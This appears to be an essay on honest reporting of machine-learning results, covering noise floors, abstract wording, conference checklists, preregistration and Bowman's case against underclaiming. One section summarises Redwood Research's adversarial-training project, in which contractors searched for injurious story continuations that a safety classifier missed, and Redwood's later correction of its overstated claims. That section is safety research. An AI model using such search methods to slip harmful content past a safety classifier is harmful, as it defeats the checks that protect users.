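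The report should also give the noise floor, which is how much results vary between training runs. Suppose five runs with the method had error rates of 25%, 27%, 28%, 29% and 31%, and five runs of ordinary fine-tuning had error rates of 38%, 39%, 40%, 41% and 42%. The standard error of the 12-point difference is then about 1.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 9 to 15 points. The report should state that this interval covers only variation between training runs, and that it isn't a forecast for the shop because it leaves out the uncertainty about moving from simulated customers to real ones.

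If the gain shrank or vanished in a larger or more realistic test, the team should report that too. Omitting a failed transfer makes the method look more promising than it is and makes the prototype look more reliable to other teams that might use it.

Finally, the report should describe the test that would settle the question, so that readers don't mistake an indicative result for an established one. Here that would be a randomised trial of the production model with real customers. If the current agent gets 10% of orders wrong, the team would need about 3,200 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%.

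### Three versions of one sentence

The team could summarise its result in the abstract in any of these ways:

- **Overstated:** "Our method reduces errors by customer-service agents by 30%."
- **Too timid:** "Our preliminary findings suggest that the method may possibly reduce some errors, but no conclusions can be drawn about real systems."
- **Accurate:** "In tests with simulated customers and a mocked database, our method cut a 1-billion-parameter agent's order errors from 40% to 28%, which justifies a trial on our production model, where its effect is unknown."

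The accurate version corrects the overstated one in five places. "Customer-service agents" becomes "a 1-billion-parameter agent" because the team tested only one model. The opening phrase adds that the customers were simulated and the database was mocked. "Reduces" becomes "cut" because the present tense suggests a general fact. "Errors" becomes "order errors" because the team didn't count other faults, such as rude replies. "By 30%" becomes "from 40% to 28%" so nobody reads it as 30 percentage points or assumes the agent now rarely makes mistakes.

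The team measured a clear fall on the prototype, so the timid version shouldn't weaken that result with "suggest", "may possibly" and "some". The uncertainty is about the production model, as the accurate version states. "No conclusions can be drawn" is also false, because the result gives the company a reason to run a trial.

Suppose the team had also tried a 7-billion-parameter model, and errors had fallen only from 20% to 19%, a drop smaller than the noise floor. The abstract would then need to add "but we found no clear improvement in a 7-billion-parameter agent". The team should also say that this result weakens the case for a production trial.

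### What existing rules require

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rejects papers that don't include its checklist. In the 2026 version, authors must state whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions and scope, and briefly justify their answer. According to the guidelines, claims should reflect how far the results can be expected to generalise. Another question covers limitations, such as testing on only a few datasets or with only a few runs, and the organisers tell reviewers not to penalise honesty about these.

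Authors still have to judge how far their own results generalise, which is the hardest part. They must also describe any language model important to their core method. This requirement probably covers the simulated customers, but the checklist has no question about whether anyone compared them with people.

Ranganath proposes more specific rules for papers on optimizers. Authors should report the following:

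1. The learning rates and weight decays they tried.
2. The learning-rate schedule, including how long the rate takes to rise at the start.
3. The momentum or decay settings.
4. Any settings peculiar to one optimizer.
5. The number of trials for each optimizer.
6. The rule for choosing the final settings.
7. Whether they tuned on training loss, validation loss or benchmark tasks.
8. Whether every baseline had the same tuning budget.

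Most of this list would suit other training methods too. It exposes unequal tuning effort, but it doesn't specify how much tuning is enough. Two optimizers given five trials each are treated equally, but both may still be badly tuned. Ranganath also advises authors who can run only small experiments to state that limit.

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for behavioural experiments on language models. Researchers who use it record the exact model versions, settings and prompts, the main outcome and the rule for interpreting it, and how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests. If they plan to test several variants, they must list them all in advance and report every result.

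Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for an initial number to pull later estimates toward it. The experiment covered 2,430 configurations, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the initial number and a typical answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions, and two rules for outliers. On an index where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. By choosing which configurations to report, a researcher could claim human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse.

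Vaccaro argues that preregistration is useful even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because the low cost makes it easier to try many configurations and report only the one that worked. Sharing the final code doesn't reveal the other configurations. A researcher could still search first and preregister the winner afterwards, so the preregistration template relies on researchers to disclose their pilot tests honestly.

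| Reporting item | NeurIPS checklist | Ranganath's list and advice | Vaccaro's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the claim | Must match the results | State if only small-scale | Separate planned tests from exploration |
| Attempts and selection | How settings were chosen, but not how many were tried | Number of trials and selection rule | Pilot history and all planned variants |
| Equal tuning of baselines | No specific question | Yes | No specific field |
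| Noise | Error bars and what they cover | Several seeds if feasible | Statistical test and decision rule |
| Failed transfers | Whether unreported runs used extra computing | Several model sizes if possible | Results from every planned model |
| Test that would settle the question | No | No | A follow-up study for surprising findings, where warranted |

These rules cannot make a stand-in representative. Even if the shop team preregistered every detail and reported the experiment perfectly, the results would show only how the method works with simulated customers.

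### Whether rules change what authors write

There is little evidence that checklists have improved reporting across AI conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five conferences for seven kinds of documentation, such as open code and hardware details. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, but the improvement began before the checklists. Only 15 of the 35 yearly trends were steeper after a conference introduced its rules than before, which is no better than chance.

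Results were more encouraging at NeurIPS, where five of seven trends steepened. The share of papers describing their hardware had been rising by 0.8 percentage points a year, and after the checklist it rose by 11.7. Authors can answer a question about hardware easily and without weakening their claims, which may be why that question had more effect.

This test could miss some benefits. A checklist that caused a single jump in reporting wouldn't necessarily make the later trend steeper, and a practice that is already common has little room to grow. Coakley and colleagues also didn't measure whether abstracts matched the evidence, so their study can't show whether the NeurIPS question about claims works.

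Other evidence on checklists is mixed. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found that authors in language research reported 8 of 10 items more often after a checklist was introduced, but reporting then stagnated over a year. The earlier figures came from a manual check of 50 papers and the later ones from authors' own answers, so some of the increase may come from authors rating themselves generously. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that only 34% of the NeurIPS 2019 reviewers who answered said the checklist helped them evaluate a submission. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that someone who invented results could complete a checklist as easily as an honest author.

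Preregistration has somewhat better support. Vaccaro cites psychology research in which preregistered studies tended to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. We would expect this if preregistration reduced selective reporting, but researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

### How Redwood Research corrected a claim

Authors can also correct their claims after publication. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on making AI systems avoid catastrophic failures almost without exception. The researchers used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophes. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which someone was hurt. The researchers used adversarial training,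 repeatedly searching for injuries the classifier missed and training it on them.

Redwood reported that adversarial training "significantly increased robustness" to the kinds of attack used in training. Contractors using the team's attack tools needed 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. The most striking figure was a fall in injurious continuations from 2.4% to 0.003%, but this came from a strict threshold on the original classifier, before any adversarial training. With adversarial training the rate was 0.002%, a difference too small to measure reliably. Even so, in its announcement, Redwood presented the work as progress toward techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of deceptive AI.

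After a reader questioned whether doubling the attack time was a substantial gain, Redwood acknowledged that its announcement had been too positive and misleading. It added a notice to the original post and published less flattering results. One researcher had written a passage in only about 40 minutes in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The paper had also reported a tenfold speedup from the attack tools, based on an informal experiment. A direct comparison found that the tools only doubled contractors' speed, at least for the mild examples the contractors mostly found.

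In its correction, Redwood lowered its claim about what the project had achieved, but it avoided the opposite mistake of concluding that adversarial training fails. The weak results could have come from Redwood's own choices, such as using small models and rarely retraining them during the attacks.

### Avoiding understatement and long caveats

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that understating what AI can do also misleads people. For example, a 2017 study found that added text confused reading-comprehension models. Later papers cited it as evidence about current systems, although by 2019 newer models made only about half as many errors on the same tests. Bowman also sampled ten analyses of pretrained language models from a 2021 conference, and none covered a model released after summer 2019.

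Bowman worries mainly about researchers' credibility. If researchers tell a company that its system doesn't work, and the company can see that it does, the company may ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Understatement also leaves society less prepared for the effects of more capable systems. Bowman still considers hype a problem, and doesn't suggest exaggerating to counter understatement.

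Bowman mostly discusses how researchers describe existing systems, but the argument also applies to prototypes. If the shop team's method had failed on the small model, writing that it "doesn't work for customer-service agents" would overgeneralise as much as the 30% claim does. A vague description of a success can also do harm, because the company might drop a useful method without testing it.

Many readers won't get through a long list of caveats, so adding more may not prevent both errors. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language-research conferences, requires a section titled "Limitations" and doesn't count it toward the page limit. This gives authors room to be thorough, but it doesn't help someone who reads only the abstract.

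The most important limits belong in the claim itself, and the others can go in the table and the limitations section. A caveat belongs in the abstract if it could change what the reader does. The abstract should say that the customers were simulated, because real customers are often harder to serve, but it probably doesn't need to give the database software version.

The team can also replace vague hedges like "may possibly" with a more informative forecast, such as "we think there is a 60% chance that the method will cut production errors by at least a tenth". If the team records its forecasts before each production trial, as OpenAI's researchers did for one of their model releases, it can later check whether its 60% forecasts come true about 60% of the time.
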